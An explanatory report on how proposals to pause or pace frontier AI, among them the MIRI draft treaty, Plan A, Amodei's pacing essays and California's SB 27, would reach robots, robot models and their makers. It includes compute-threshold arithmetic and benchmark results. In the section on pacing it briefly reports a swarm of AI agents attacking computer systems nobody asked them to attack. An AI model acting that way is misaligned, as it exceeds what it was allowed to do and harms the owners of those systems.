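# Robots and embodied AI in proposals to pause or slow frontier AI development

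## Slowdown proposals and embodied AI: the background

A slowdown of frontier AI is a deliberate limit on how far or how fast developers advance frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. The idea reached a wide public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Researchers, legislators and some heads of AI companies have since put forward their own versions. Most of these proposals deal with models and the computing power behind them, with little on embodied AI, meaning AI that senses and acts in the physical world through a machine such as a robot, a vehicle or a drone. By late 2026 the two subjects overlapped, because the models targeted by slowdown proposals were also steering robots.

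### Pausing and pacing

Supporters of a slowdown mostly fear that developers will build systems they cannot control. Nobody can reliably check what a trained model will do in circumstances its developers never tested, and the more a model can do unaided, the more harm an unexpected failure would cause. Misuse is a more immediate worry, since a model that helps a biologist plan an experiment may also help someone plan an attack. Supporters also worry about the pace of development. If AI systems do more and more of the research behind their successors, each generation could arrive before anyone has understood the last, and a company that stops to test loses ground to one that doesn't. A slowdown would give safety researchers time to find better methods and governments time to pass rules before it is too late for them to have an effect.

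A pause halts a defined kind of AI development for a set time or until stated conditions are met. For example, a law could forbid anyone to train a model larger than today's until an inspectorate had approved a safety test. Pacing lets development continue but limits how fast capabilities advance, as would a law that let each developer double its training computation no more than once a year. Drafters of a pause must specify what triggers it and how it ends, while drafters of pacing rules need a measure of speed that developers and regulators both accept. Critics of pauses also object that chips and training methods keep improving while training is halted, so ending the pause could cause the jump in capabilities it was meant to prevent. Pacing partly answers that objection but requires supervision for as long as it lasts.

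Neither kind of slowdown restricts existing models unless its text specifically covers them. Companies could keep selling these models and connecting them to machines. This matters a lot for robotics, because much of the work consists of fitting an existing model to a body.

### Why the rules count computation

A law about frontier models has to say which models it means, preferably before anyone has built them. Tests of capability come too late for that, so most drafters count computation instead. Training a model consists of an enormous number of additions and multiplications. One such operation is a FLOP, and for the usual kind of language model a developer can estimate the total in advance:

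training FLOP ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. The factor of six is there because each parameter is used in about two operations per token to make a prediction, and about four more to calculate how to correct it. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about 1.8e25 FLOP, an 18 followed by 24 zeros.

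A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 1e25 FLOP. Thresholds are practical for regulators because developers know roughly how much computation a training run will take before it begins. Runs of that size need thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, which makes them expensive and hard to hide, and the rule doesn't affect small developers. More computation has also generally produced more capable models, but the relationship is loose. Better methods reach the same ability with fewer operations, and further training can add a skill to a finished model with a small fraction of the original computation.

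A compute threshold also doesn't account for what the model is connected to. A model that drafts letters would have the same FLOP count if it were connected to a forklift.

### From an instruction to a movement

When someone tells a humanoid robot to unload the dishwasher, its software has to turn the order into signals to a few dozen motors within seconds. In a common design, a general model plans the task, a robot model produces the movements, and a fast controller carries them out. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes this design before proposing a change to it.

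The planner is a general model that can read images as well as text. It takes the order and the view from the robot's cameras and produces a list of steps: walk to the dishwasher, open the door, pull out the lower rack, take the nearest plate, put it in the cupboard. In *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, Williams (2026) traces the method to SayCan, a system that Google researchers released in April 2022. In SayCan, a language model broke a request to clean up a spill into smaller jobs, such as fetching a rag and going to the spill. The model supplied ordinary knowledge, for example that a placemat makes a poor rag.

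Newer planners also monitor the task as the robot carries it out. Gemini Robotics ER (embodied reasoning) 2, which Google DeepMind released in July 2026, passes each step to the movement software, tracks progress and can trigger another attempt if a step fails. It handles tasks that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions, according to *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026). Such planners often run in a data centre, and the robot reaches them over a network. Williams points out that OpenAI's Astra is far too large to fit on board.

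A robot model is an AI model that turns camera images, other sensor data and instructions such as "take the nearest plate" into robot movements. Engineers call many of these vision-language-action models, or VLAs. The output is a row of numbers, typically the position and rotation of the gripper at the end of the arm, and the model produces a new row each time it receives new images. Google's RT-2, which Williams calls the first VLA, came in versions of 5 to 55 billion parameters. The largest needed four AI chips outside the robot and produced only one to three commands a second, too slow for many manual tasks. Developers have since made smaller models that run on processors inside the robot. One of these is Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics On-Device 2, and a robot running it can keep working when the network fails.

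The controller, at the bottom, keeps the machine upright and moves each joint to the position set by the robot model. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic, estimates that real-time control of a legged robot requires roughly 83 commands a second. The general language models it tested could issue only 0.2 to 0.4 a second, even without reasoning first. A humanoid that waited between two and a half and five seconds for each correction would fall before the second one arrived. Even when the researchers removed the effect of delay by freezing the simulation between commands, no model ever got a collapsed humanoid back on its feet.

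### Who trains which part

A frontier AI company trains the planner in large data centres on text, images and much else, and sells it for many uses besides robotics. Compute thresholds are meant to cover this kind of training.

Developers usually build a robot model from an existing general model. For RT-2, Google's researchers took a vision-language model and trained it further on 130,000 robot demonstrations. Collecting demonstrations is slow manual work. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, the designer of a set of humanoid challenges says that somebody steers the robot through a task by remote control hundreds of times, and the developers then train a model on the recordings. He had expected inserting a key and spreading peanut butter to require a sense of touch, but the robotics company Physical Intelligence did both with cameras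 alone by adding more demonstrations. Robot models are therefore often limited by the supply of recorded movement, which a firm can gather in a warehouse full of robot arms without owning a large data centre.

Controllers can take even less computing to train. An individual developer's project, *nanoG1*, trained a walking controller for the Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, in 58.9 seconds on a single graphics processor. Six days earlier, the first version had taken 6.1 hours. The controller learned by trial and error in simulation, without human demonstrations. It handles only walking at a commanded speed, not anything involving the hands, but it suggests how little computing the control layer may need.

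A robot's hardware limits its strength, reach and battery life. Within those limits, what it can do depends on its software, which an owner can replace overnight. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that tasks it had taught only to ALOHA 2, a two-armed research robot, also worked on Apollo, a humanoid from the American firm Apptronik, and that the transfer worked in the other direction too. Parada writes that the July 2026 on-device model adapts to an unfamiliar two-armed robot within hours, typically from fewer than 200 examples. These are the developer's reports about its own products, but even so, they make it hard to regard a robot's abilities as fixed when it leaves the factory. A kitchen robot that could only wipe tables in spring might unload the dishwasher by autumn without any new parts.

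### Where the layers are merging

The division into three is a convention, and researchers have started to depart from it. Huh and colleagues removed the robot model. In their system, Astra directly calls ready-made skills from a library (walk to a place, pick, place, open a drawer, pick from a drawer) and receives a report on whether each one worked. The robot, a Unitree G1, first explored an unfamiliar kitchen and recorded what it saw, and Astra used the recordings to build a digital copy of the room. The G1 then cleared away coffee bags and spoiled cartons, and fetched medicine from a drawer that was out of its sight when the request came. The researchers collected no training data for that kitchen and trained no new movement model. They also describe the planner as replaceable, so someone could swap in a better general model without changing anything else.

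Earlier language models gave high-level instructions, whereas Astra can specify the exact positions a gripper should move through. Williams reports that it briefly led a robot-control benchmark called RoboDojo, ahead of specialised models. However, it pauses for seconds at a time before a movement. Williams found researchers divided about what comes next. One at ETH Zurich thought a single large model might eventually handle both reasoning and movement, while one at Princeton expected robots to keep a small local model, because Astra reacts too slowly to sudden changes and connections drop. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay from MIT, goes further, arguing that general AI agents may soon be able to operate any physical robot, though it acknowledges that delay and unreliability are still drawbacks in safety-critical work.

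Results so far favour keeping a specialised robot model in the system. In the Anthropic study, general models that moved a simulated arm directly completed between 0 and 5.5 percent of kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on a stove. They did far better when they supervised a pretrained robot model, but the pair still did worse than the robot model alone. With earlier general models as supervisors, the pair lost most of the robot model's ability, and only the best recent ones kept most of it. The strongest supervisors did, however, help on tasks that the robot model could not do by itself. The models in that study predate Astra, but a later simulation contest, RoboColiseum, included it. A Chinese report on the contest, 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, describes mixed results. Four leading general models beat specialised robot models at following instructions and understanding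 space, but all four lost to a specialised model on jobs such as opening doors and pouring. In one episode a general model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it badly. When told to grip the handles, it lifted the pot without trouble.

### What robots could do in late 2026

Google DeepMind announced its newest robot model, Gemini Robotics 2.5, on 10 November 2026 (Parada, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, 2026). The company tested it on more than 200 tasks. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot "Brain," Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) reports that success rates rose by 30 to 100 percent over earlier models, depending on the task, and that the robots worked 20 to 30 percent faster. The July model's results had varied widely by task. On the Apollo humanoid, it succeeded in 92 percent of attempts to unscrew a light bulb, 36 percent of attempts to screw one in, and 32 percent of attempts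 to use a dustpan, according to company figures collected in Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*. Even if the 36 percent rate doubled, the robot would still fail to screw in the bulb in 28 percent of attempts.

In the best-known result, Google DeepMind worked with Apptronik and Mercedes-Benz to put Apollo 2 humanoids on car production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. The robot picked loose metal brackets out of a bin in the order the line needed them and placed them in sorted containers. An embodied reasoning model tracked the workflow while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands, and the robot succeeded 96 percent of the time. Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said that a few more weeks of training had improved performance markedly and that little of the gain was lost on the real line. The journalist 宋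 (2026) reported his remark in *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* and noted that the company did not say how long the task took, how many trials it ran or how fast the line moved.

Those omissions make the 96 percent figure hard to interpret. If it applies to each bracket and a container holds ten, only about two in three containers would be free of errors (0.96 to the tenth power is 0.66). If it applies to whole containers, the robot is much closer to being useful. Mercedes-Benz and its partners call the project a proof of concept, which is a fair description based on the published facts.

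Two weeks later, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested general models in *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026). It gave frontier language models direct control of a simulated Unitree G1 with three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The ten tasks came from household and light industrial work. Some required the model to work out an answer, such as a checkmate in one move or a sum on an abacus, and then carry it out with the robot's hands. Others involved carrying a box to a shelf, fitting a part onto a cart delivered by a conveyor, watering plants, or walking to a goal. Each model practised every task five times and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It was then tested on ten new scenes per task, with different rooms, lighting and details. A full success earned 100 points, and partial progress earned partial credit.

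OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first with a score of 71.0 and succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored episodes. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 57.5 with 43 successes, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 53.7 with 41. Astra made no mistakes at the toy piano, the abacus or the conveyor. Every model walked the robot to its goal every time.

Nearly all the models failed the dishwasher task, which required moving a single dish from a table to the rack. Across all models, Artificial Analysis counted five dishes in the rack after 90 episodes. No model finished with any laundry in the washing machine. These failures agree with the RoboColiseum result that awkward or soft objects cause more trouble than reasoning does, though Astra's perfect record on the conveyor task shows that precise handling is possible. With only ten scored episodes per task, small differences between models mean little. The whole test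 also took place in simulation, where dropping a plate has no consequences and the physics is only as good as the software.

### Which parts a rule about models would reach

The developers of these systems do not discuss slowdown rules in their descriptions, so the effects of such rules have to be inferred from how the machines work and who makes them. On the Mercedes-Benz lines, one company supplied both the planner and the robot model, and another built the body. In the Stanford kitchen, the planner came from OpenAI, the skill library from a university team, and the body from Unitree, a Chinese manufacturer.

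A rule against training any model above some compute threshold would cover the dishwasher robot's next planner if that planner is a new frontier model, but the current planner would keep working. The robot model might fall below the threshold, because its developer adds a modest amount of training to a model that someone else has already finished. Much would depend on whether the rule also counts the earlier training. Training the controller takes far too little compute to reach the threshold. The body involves no training, so its manufacturer could keep building thousands more, each ready for whatever software the rule still allows.

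The outcome changes again if general models take over a robot's movements, as Astra has begun to do. A limit on frontier models would then restrict how robots move as well as how they plan, and it would affect manufacturers that have never trained a model. Drafters of a slowdown therefore have to decide whether a rule that covers a robot's planner should also cover its movement model, its body, or both.

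## What existing proposals say, and which robots they would catch

Two well-known slowdown proposals mention robots explicitly and treat them in nearly opposite ways. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would halt the training of larger models but encourage research on robots for specific tasks. Plan A, the US-Chinese deal recommended in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), would cap the number of robots. Most other proposals limit models, companies or research budgets, so their effect on robots has to be inferred from the wording. That effect depends on who trained the robot's software and at what scale.

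### Four questions and four developers

How a slowdown rule would affect a developer's business depends mostly on which activity the rule limits, above what threshold, for whom, and with what exceptions.

A proposal may restrict training a model, researching new methods, releasing a model or using one. A ban on use, unlike a ban on training, could stop a machine that has worked safely for years. Thresholds are usually set in FLOP, but they can also be set in dollars, chips or, in Plan A, robots. Some rules apply to everyone, while others apply only to companies above a certain size and may miss a small firm whose product is just as capable. A firm planning a factory can rely on an exception written into the rules, but not on one left to an official's discretion.

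Even if it doesn't mention robots, a treaty that limits all training above a certain size also limits the training of robot models above that size, unless another clause exempts them.

Four imaginary developers make the differences easier to see:

- The frontier company trains a general model in large data centres and sells access to it. Some of its customers use the model as the planner for their robots.
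- The robotics firm downloads an open-weight model, meaning one whose trained parameters anyone can obtain, and trains it further on recorded demonstrations until it can move a pair of arms. It spends far less than $1 billion a year.
- The body maker builds humanoids that run other companies' models. At most, it trains a small walking controller.
- The defence contractor builds drones and ground vehicles that navigate and act without an operator, using modest models that it trains itself.

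Some companies would count as both frontier companies and robotics firms. Google DeepMind, for example, supplied both the planner and the robot model on the Mercedes-Benz lines.

### Early calls for a halt

The Future of Life Institute's letter of March 2023 was a non-binding appeal. Its threshold, "more powerful than GPT-4", used OpenAI's model as the benchmark. This made reasonable sense for chatbots, because anyone could give two of them the same exam, but the comparison does not work for robot models. Google's RT-2, released a few months later, could control a gripper but would have scored below GPT-4 on any written test. A robotics laboratory that wanted to comply would have had to decide for itself whether "powerful" referred to controlling a robot or to answering written questions.

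The letter is now mainly of historical interest. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues that a pause "made little sense back then". The models of 2023 could not act as agents in any coherent way, he says, so researchers would have had little to study in the time gained.

The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 moved the threshold from an existing product to a future capability. Scher and colleagues report that tens of thousands of people signed it. The signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only with "broad scientific consensus" that the work would be safe and controllable and with "strong public buy-in". Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, which doesn't include dexterity. If the signatories meant the same thing, a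 robot model that folds shirts faster than any person would be far outside the ban. A frontier company would have to stop somewhere short of superintelligence, and the planners it sells to robot owners would stop improving at the same point. The statement doesn't specify that point, so a company could not use it to decide which training run to cancel.

### A treaty that permits some robotics

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival. They wrote their treaty to show what the prohibition could look like in practice. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states, run by an Executive Council on which each has a veto. A technical body would do the daily work.

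A robot's software clearly counts as AI under the draft, because Article II defines AI as a computational system that performs tasks requiring, among other things, "taking actions in physical, social or cyber domains". The authors adapted the definition from a US Senate bill on whistleblowers and concede that it may be too broad. They would like to exclude "obviously-safe" systems such as spellcheckers and image recognition.

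#### The training limits

The draft bans any training run of more than 1e24 FLOP. That is a tenth of the level at which the European Union's AI Act presumes systemic risk, and Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had already passed the draft's limit by mid-2025. The ceiling for further training of a finished model ("post-training") is 1e23 FLOP. Between 1e22 FLOP and the ceiling, a developer must hand over its code, its data and an estimate of the computation, then wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the training site. It may use only techniques on an approved list. Below 1e22 FLOP it needs no permission. Scher and colleagues calculate that 1e22 FLOP takes about a week on 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost around $500,000 in 2025.

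The frontier company would therefore have to stop training larger models. It could still sell its existing planner, since the draft lets companies keep running the models they have.

For the robotics firm, the crucial point is whether the computation behind the downloaded model counts against it. The draft gives a fairly clear answer. It classes any training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training, and the limit applies to the computation in that run. The firm could start from a model that took 1e25 FLOP to train, add up to 1e23 of its own under supervision, or add less than 1e22 without asking anyone. (How near robot models come to those figures is a separate calculation.)

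These thresholds could change while the firm is mid-project. If waiting would pose a security risk, the head of the technical body may change a threshold immediately for thirty days, after which the change needs the Executive Council's approval. Scher and colleagues want this flexibility because a fixed threshold would permit more and more capable models. They cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. A robotics firm that trains at 5e21 FLOP might be free of oversight one month and need two governments' inspectors the next. It would also have to show them its training data, which for a household robot means video from inside people's homes.

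Article II presumes that development that crosses a limit without authorisation has "the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". A firm that exceeded the post-training limit while teaching a robot to stack crates would therefore face the same presumption as a secret superintelligence project.

#### Exceptions for vehicles and "specific tasks"

Article IV lets the technical body authorise "specific carveouts" for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and whatever else its head deems safe. A carve-out could permit supervised training runs above 1e24 FLOP or create a presumption of approval for smaller monitored runs. Self-driving vehicles are the only robots named, although a surgical robot might count as medical technology and the final category could include any robot. The term "self-driving vehicles" would cover an unmanned military truck as well as a taxi,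 but it is unclear from the article whether this is intended.

Developers have no right to an exception. The technical body "may" grant one, but either member of the Executive Council can veto it. An American or Chinese humanoid company that wanted to train a very large robot model would therefore need the other country's consent.

Article VIII, on research, is more permissive. It restricts only work that would materially advance progress toward superintelligence or make the treaty harder to verify. Research on particular applications "is permitted and encouraged" as long as it "does not advance general cognitive capabilities". The examples include "robotics for specific tasks", drug discovery and climate modelling.

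A model that welds one kind of seam clearly fits that description. But much of robotics, including Google DeepMind's recent work, has been moving away from specific tasks. A robot model that could handle any object in any kitchen would be general in its tasks but might contribute nothing to abstract reasoning. The article combines the two tests without specifying which decides such a case. A drafter who wants to protect household robots should probably drop "for specific tasks" and keep the test of general cognition. One worried about general-purpose robots would do the reverse.

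Article VIII might also cover methods that robotics researchers invent. Suppose a laboratory finds a way to teach a robot from ten demonstrations instead of hundreds. If the same method made language models much cheaper to train, it would resemble the research that Article VIII restricts, even though its inventors only wanted to improve a robot. Under the draft, a Research Controls division would interpret the boundary of restricted research and could also change it, so robotics laboratories would regularly need its rulings.

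The definition of superintelligence might also depend on robots. The draft describes an AI with cognitive performance so far above human levels that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Whether a model could execute such a plan depends partly on what it can control. Read literally, the definition could exclude a model in a world with few robots and include the same model in a world with a hundred million. The definition refers to cognitive performance, so this reading is probably unintended, but the wording allows it.

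#### The chips inside robots

The limits on training and research would have little effect on the company that makes the robot's body. The treaty's rules on chips could affect it much more, though Scher and colleagues evidently wrote them with data centres in mind.

Article V requires every "covered chip cluster" to be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. A cluster is any set of AI chips with more computing capacity or more memory than 16 H100s, if the chips are in one place or work together over a network. The definition of AI chips includes graphics processors and other accelerators, with no exception for those inside machines. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total. If each humanoid robot carried a processor with 64 gigabytes, twenty robots would match that total, and a warehouse with twenty-one would contain a covered cluster.

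The draft gives server racks and supercomputers as examples and leaves the exact definition of AI chips to an annex. The authors say they chose the limit so that ordinary people would not break it by accident. An annex could exempt chips that are built into a machine and cannot easily train models together. Without that exemption, any business with a few dozen robots might have to admit foreign inspectors.

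Sales raise the same problem. Article VI presumes approval for transfers of AI chips among member states and denial for transfers to anyone outside. Selling a humanoid that contains an AI chip would presumably count as a transfer, so the body maker could lose its customers in countries that had not joined. The Executive Council could also limit how many AI chips the world makes each year, with allowance for replacements and "modest expansion for approved applications". If robots needed those chips, the quota would limit robots too, unless they counted as an approved application.

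Article VIII also restricts research on faster or more efficient AI chips. A robot's onboard computer has to run on a battery, so without more efficient chips, robots could be slower to get larger models for as long as the treaty lasted. The treaty could hold back robotics in all these ways even though its text explicitly encourages the field.

### Plan A's limit on the number of robots

Plan A, by six members of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, describes a scenario in which the United States and China reach a deal in 2029 and the world delays superintelligence until 2040. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without the deal. When the group announced Plan A in July 2026, it described the scenario as a recommendation and not a prediction.

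The deal would slow development partly by requiring AI companies to publish how they train their models, under a rule called "total research transparency". Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the six, explained the scheme on the 80,000 Hours podcast, in an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). The agreement would eventually include every country that controls a major AI programme or part of the chip supply chain. Each government would regulate its own companies, and the others could verify what it was doing. In the mid-2030s the parties would pause development at AI that outperforms top human experts, and could extend the pause if nobody had found a way to make more capable systems safe.

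The scenario caps robots separately. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the scenario, quotes the central passage, in which the member countries agree to restrict "AI-enabled industry" to special economic zones, which they monitor much as they monitor data centres. They also limit growth in robot production and computing power to a factor of four each year. In 2032 the American cap is 80 million robots and computing power equal to 5 billion H100s. Companies trade permits, and the price reaches about $200,000 per robot.

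By ordinary standards, this is a loose pacing rule. A country that made 1.25 million robots in 2029 and grew at the maximum rate would make 80 million in 2032. The cap restricts anyone only because demand in the scenario grows even faster, along with the rest of an AI-transformed economy. The growth limit applies to production, but the quoted terms don't specify whether "a cap of 80M robots" means the number made in a year or the number in existence. If it means the number in existence, scrapping an old robot would make room for a new one.

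The body maker is the main target. It would need permits whatever software its robots ran, even a small model. The cap would not limit what the robotics firm could train, but the firm would have fewer bodies to sell its models for. It might also have to publish its methods, depending on how far the transparency rule extends beyond general models. The effect on the defence contractor depends largely on whether drones count as robots.

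Unless onboard processors become far more powerful, the case for the robot cap has to rest mainly on what robots do, because the chips inside them would make up a small share of total computing power. Even if each of the 80 million robots carried the computing power of a whole H100, which would be a lot for a machine on batteries, together they would have 1.6 percent of the 5 billion H100s' worth allowed under the computing cap. At a tenth of an H100 each, they would have 0.16 percent. For comparison, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports that the verification scheme aims to give the United States confidence that at least 98.5 percent of China's chips are in sites it can audit. Robots with a whole H100 each would slightly exceed the remaining 1.5 percent, while robots with a tenth of one would use up about a tenth of it.

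The review offers two such reasons. A cap would soften the economic shock of mass automation, and it would make it harder to rebuild chip factories quickly if the deal broke down. The second reason follows from the aim of making progress reversible. Rodriguez and Cox record that Kokotajlo wants the data centres built after the deal to be destroyed if the deal collapses, so that a renewed race would start roughly where the old one stopped. A country with tens of millions of robots might quickly replace what it had lost, so the scenario also provides for bombing the robots or having them destroy themselves. The reviewer wonders how reliable those provisions are and whether they make the cap redundant.

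The same reviewer largely endorses Plan A but expects the robot cap to be its hardest part to negotiate. A per-capita limit would erode China's lead over the United States in robots, while the United States would object to a limit based on how many robots each country already had. The two governments would also argue over what counts as a robot. The reviewer suggests leaving the cap out of the main deal and returning to it a year or two later, and is unsure whether an international cap is worth pursuing.

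The suggestion to wait is persuasive for chip factories, because robots could do little to rebuild them in the early years. It is weaker for the economic shock, as the reviewer recognises, because the review's median forecast for a large labour shock is 2031, a year before the scenario's cap takes effect. If the cap counts machines and every robot needs a $200,000 permit, manufacturers will also stop making small, simple robots and put as much capability as they can into each permitted one. A cap based on some measure of working capacity would avoid this but be much harder to write.

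### Limits on how fast companies advance

In essays from September and November 2026, Amodei rejects a halt and asks for a slower pace. He calls this "pacing the frontier" in the September essay, which links to a July 2026 letter of the same title. He writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

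The essay proposes three steps. First, frontier AI companies would give embedded evaluators employee-level access. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to embedding evaluators.

Amodei wants to slow down because AI now does much of the work of building its successors, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Both reasons concern software rather than robots, and the three steps are addressed to frontier AI companies. Still, evaluators with an employee's access could presumably look at a company's robotics work too. That possibility is not remote, since Anthropic has tested how well its models control robots. The body maker and the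 robotics firm would come under the scheme only if someone classed them as frontier companies.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) uses these ideas to outline legislation with five elements. Developers would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. The law would also set "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement", in which AI repeatedly builds better AI, and pace frontier development as a whole. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Risk assessment is the easiest element to extend to robots. Legislators could require the developer of a general model to assess what it does when it controls a machine, without passing a separate law on robots or imposing any duty on their manufacturers.

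#### California's SB 27

State Senator Josh Becker's Keeping Human Control of AI Act, a California bill introduced on 8 December 2026, has more exact terms. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) describe and support the bill in *Analyzing SB 27*, though they are frank about its weaknesses. They also advised one of its sponsoring organisations, and Lifland and Halstead helped write Plan A.

The bill applies its limits to a "very large frontier developer", defined as a company that has both trained at least one model with more than 1e25 FLOP and spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the past twelve months, including computing and staff pay. A robotics company that spent $2 billion a year on this research but never trained a model of that size would be exempt.

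From 1 April 2027, such a developer could devote only a certain percentage of its computing to frontier research and development. After finishing a new frontier model, it would also have to wait before using the model to automate its own frontier research. During the wait, it could still train, test and secure the model and serve it to customers. The bill does not yet specify the percentage or the length of the wait.

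The waiting period would not keep a new model out of robots, because customers could use it immediately, including as a robot's planner. A warehouse could let the model direct its forklifts weeks before the developer's own researchers could let it write training code. This is consistent with the bill's purpose, which is to slow the use of AI to improve AI. A legislator more worried about untested models in machines would need a different rule, one that delays release to robot operators.

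It is less clear how the restriction would apply to a frontier company that operates its own robots. Lifland and colleagues give a short list of what a developer may do with the model during the wait, and running its own delivery robots is not on it. But they say the restriction is meant to keep the model out of frontier research, and delivering parcels is not frontier research. The final wording of the bill would have to specify whether this use is allowed.

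The cap on research computing also raises a classification problem. If training a robot model counts as frontier research, the robotics team must compete with the language-model team for a fixed allowance, and may well lose. If it doesn't count, a company can understate its research share by labelling work as robotics. Lifland and colleagues worry that developers could choose measurement methods that minimise the share they report. They also point out that the cap and the waiting period cover only models above 1e25 FLOP, so companies could do their research with smaller ones. Start-ups, they add, could use the newest frontier models for research without any wait, which would apply to robotics start-ups too.

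Starting in July 2027, SB 27 would also let California's Office of Emergency Services limit the rate of AI progress in other ways. The office might then make a rule that affects robots, depending on how the legislature restricts that power.

#### Proposals in Congress

Three federal proposals were also under discussion in December 2026: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. According to *The strongest AI bills yet*, published that month by the news site Transformer, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, and would make developers liable for their models' unintended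 actions against third parties.

An approval rule would delay a robot's planner along with every other use of the same model, but SB 27's waiting period would not. The liability clause may matter even more for robots. If a general model steered a forklift into a bystander, the victim might have a claim against the model's developer as well as the forklift's owner. For the robotics firm and the defence contractor, the effect of each bill depends on whether their own models meet its definition of a covered model.

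### Coverage by developer

The table applies each proposal to the main work of the four developers. "No" means the proposal's subject or threshold excludes the developer, and "uncertain" means the answer depends on a definition, a number or an official's decision that is still open. The entries are inferences from general wording, except those based on the MIRI treaty's clauses on vehicles and robotics or on the cap in Plan A.

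| Proposal | Frontier company | Robotics firm | Body maker | Defence contractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute letter, 2023 | Yes | Uncertain: no clear way to compare a robot model with GPT-4 | No: trains no large model | Uncertain: same comparison |
| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | Yes, if it works towards superintelligence | No, if its model only controls movement | No | No, unless it works towards superintelligence |
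| MIRI draft treaty (Scher and colleagues) | Yes: no new model above 1e24 FLOP | Yes above 1e22 FLOP of added training; uncertain whether general-purpose robotics research is exempt | Uncertain: depends on whether chip rules cover onboard processors | Yes above 1e22 FLOP; uncertain whether the vehicle exception includes military machines |
| Plan A (AI Futures Project) | Yes | Uncertain: depends on the reach of research transparency | Yes: needs a permit for each robot | Uncertain: depends on whether drones and military vehicles count as robots |
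| Pacing essays (Amodei) | Yes | Uncertain: depends on who counts as a frontier company | No: trains no frontier model | Uncertain: same definition |
| SB 27 (Lifland and colleagues) | Yes, if it passes both the 1e25 FLOP and $1 billion tests | No: passes neither test | No | No, unless it passes both tests |
| MONITOR, FRONTIER and SAFE AI proposals | Yes, though the duties differ | Uncertain: depends on which models each bill covers | Uncertain: may depend on who answers for a model inside a machine | Uncertain: depends on which models each bill covers |

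## Working out whether a limit on computing power reaches robot developers

Two short formulas estimate a robot model's training computation closely enough to compare it with most proposed limits. For models whose developers have published the necessary figures, the estimate is usually far below 1e25 FLOP but close to the lower limits in the MIRI draft treaty. It can rise tenfold or more if the rule also counts the computation used to train the general model that the robot model is built on. A limit that doesn't apply to robot developers can still affect them, because it may change chip prices and which general models they can use.

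### Estimating one training run

The usual formula, 6 × parameters × training tokens, needs facts about the model and its data. The alternative needs facts about the hardware:

training FLOP ≈ chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

A chip's peak speed is the number of operations per second its manufacturer quotes. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed achieved in practice, often half or less, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. The European Commission (2025) describes both methods in its guidelines on general-purpose models, and PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports two of its examples. Training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens is estimated to take 7.5e22 FLOP. Training another model for 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s is estimated to take 6.5e23 FLOP, which implies a utilisation of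 about 49 percent.

OpenVLA, an open robot model with 7 billion parameters, makes a good test case because its developers published so much about it. According to *OpenVLA* (2024), they trained it on 64 of Nvidia's A100 chips for 14 days, or about 21,500 chip-hours. An A100 performs at most 312 trillion operations per second at the usual precision. Assuming 40 percent utilisation:

21,500 hours × 3,600 seconds × 3.12e14 × 0.4 ≈ 1e22 FLOP

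The other formula requires an estimate of the number of tokens. The developers used 970,000 recorded demonstrations and went through them 27 times. The model divides each camera image into 256 patches and treats each patch as a token, so an image, its instruction and the seven numbers that describe the movement come to roughly 300 tokens. If an average recording contains 40 images, the total is about 310 billion tokens:

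6 × 7e9 × 3.1e11 ≈ 1.3e22 FLOP

The two results are close, though the second depends on the guess that each recording has 40 images. With 30 images in each, the second result would be 1e22.

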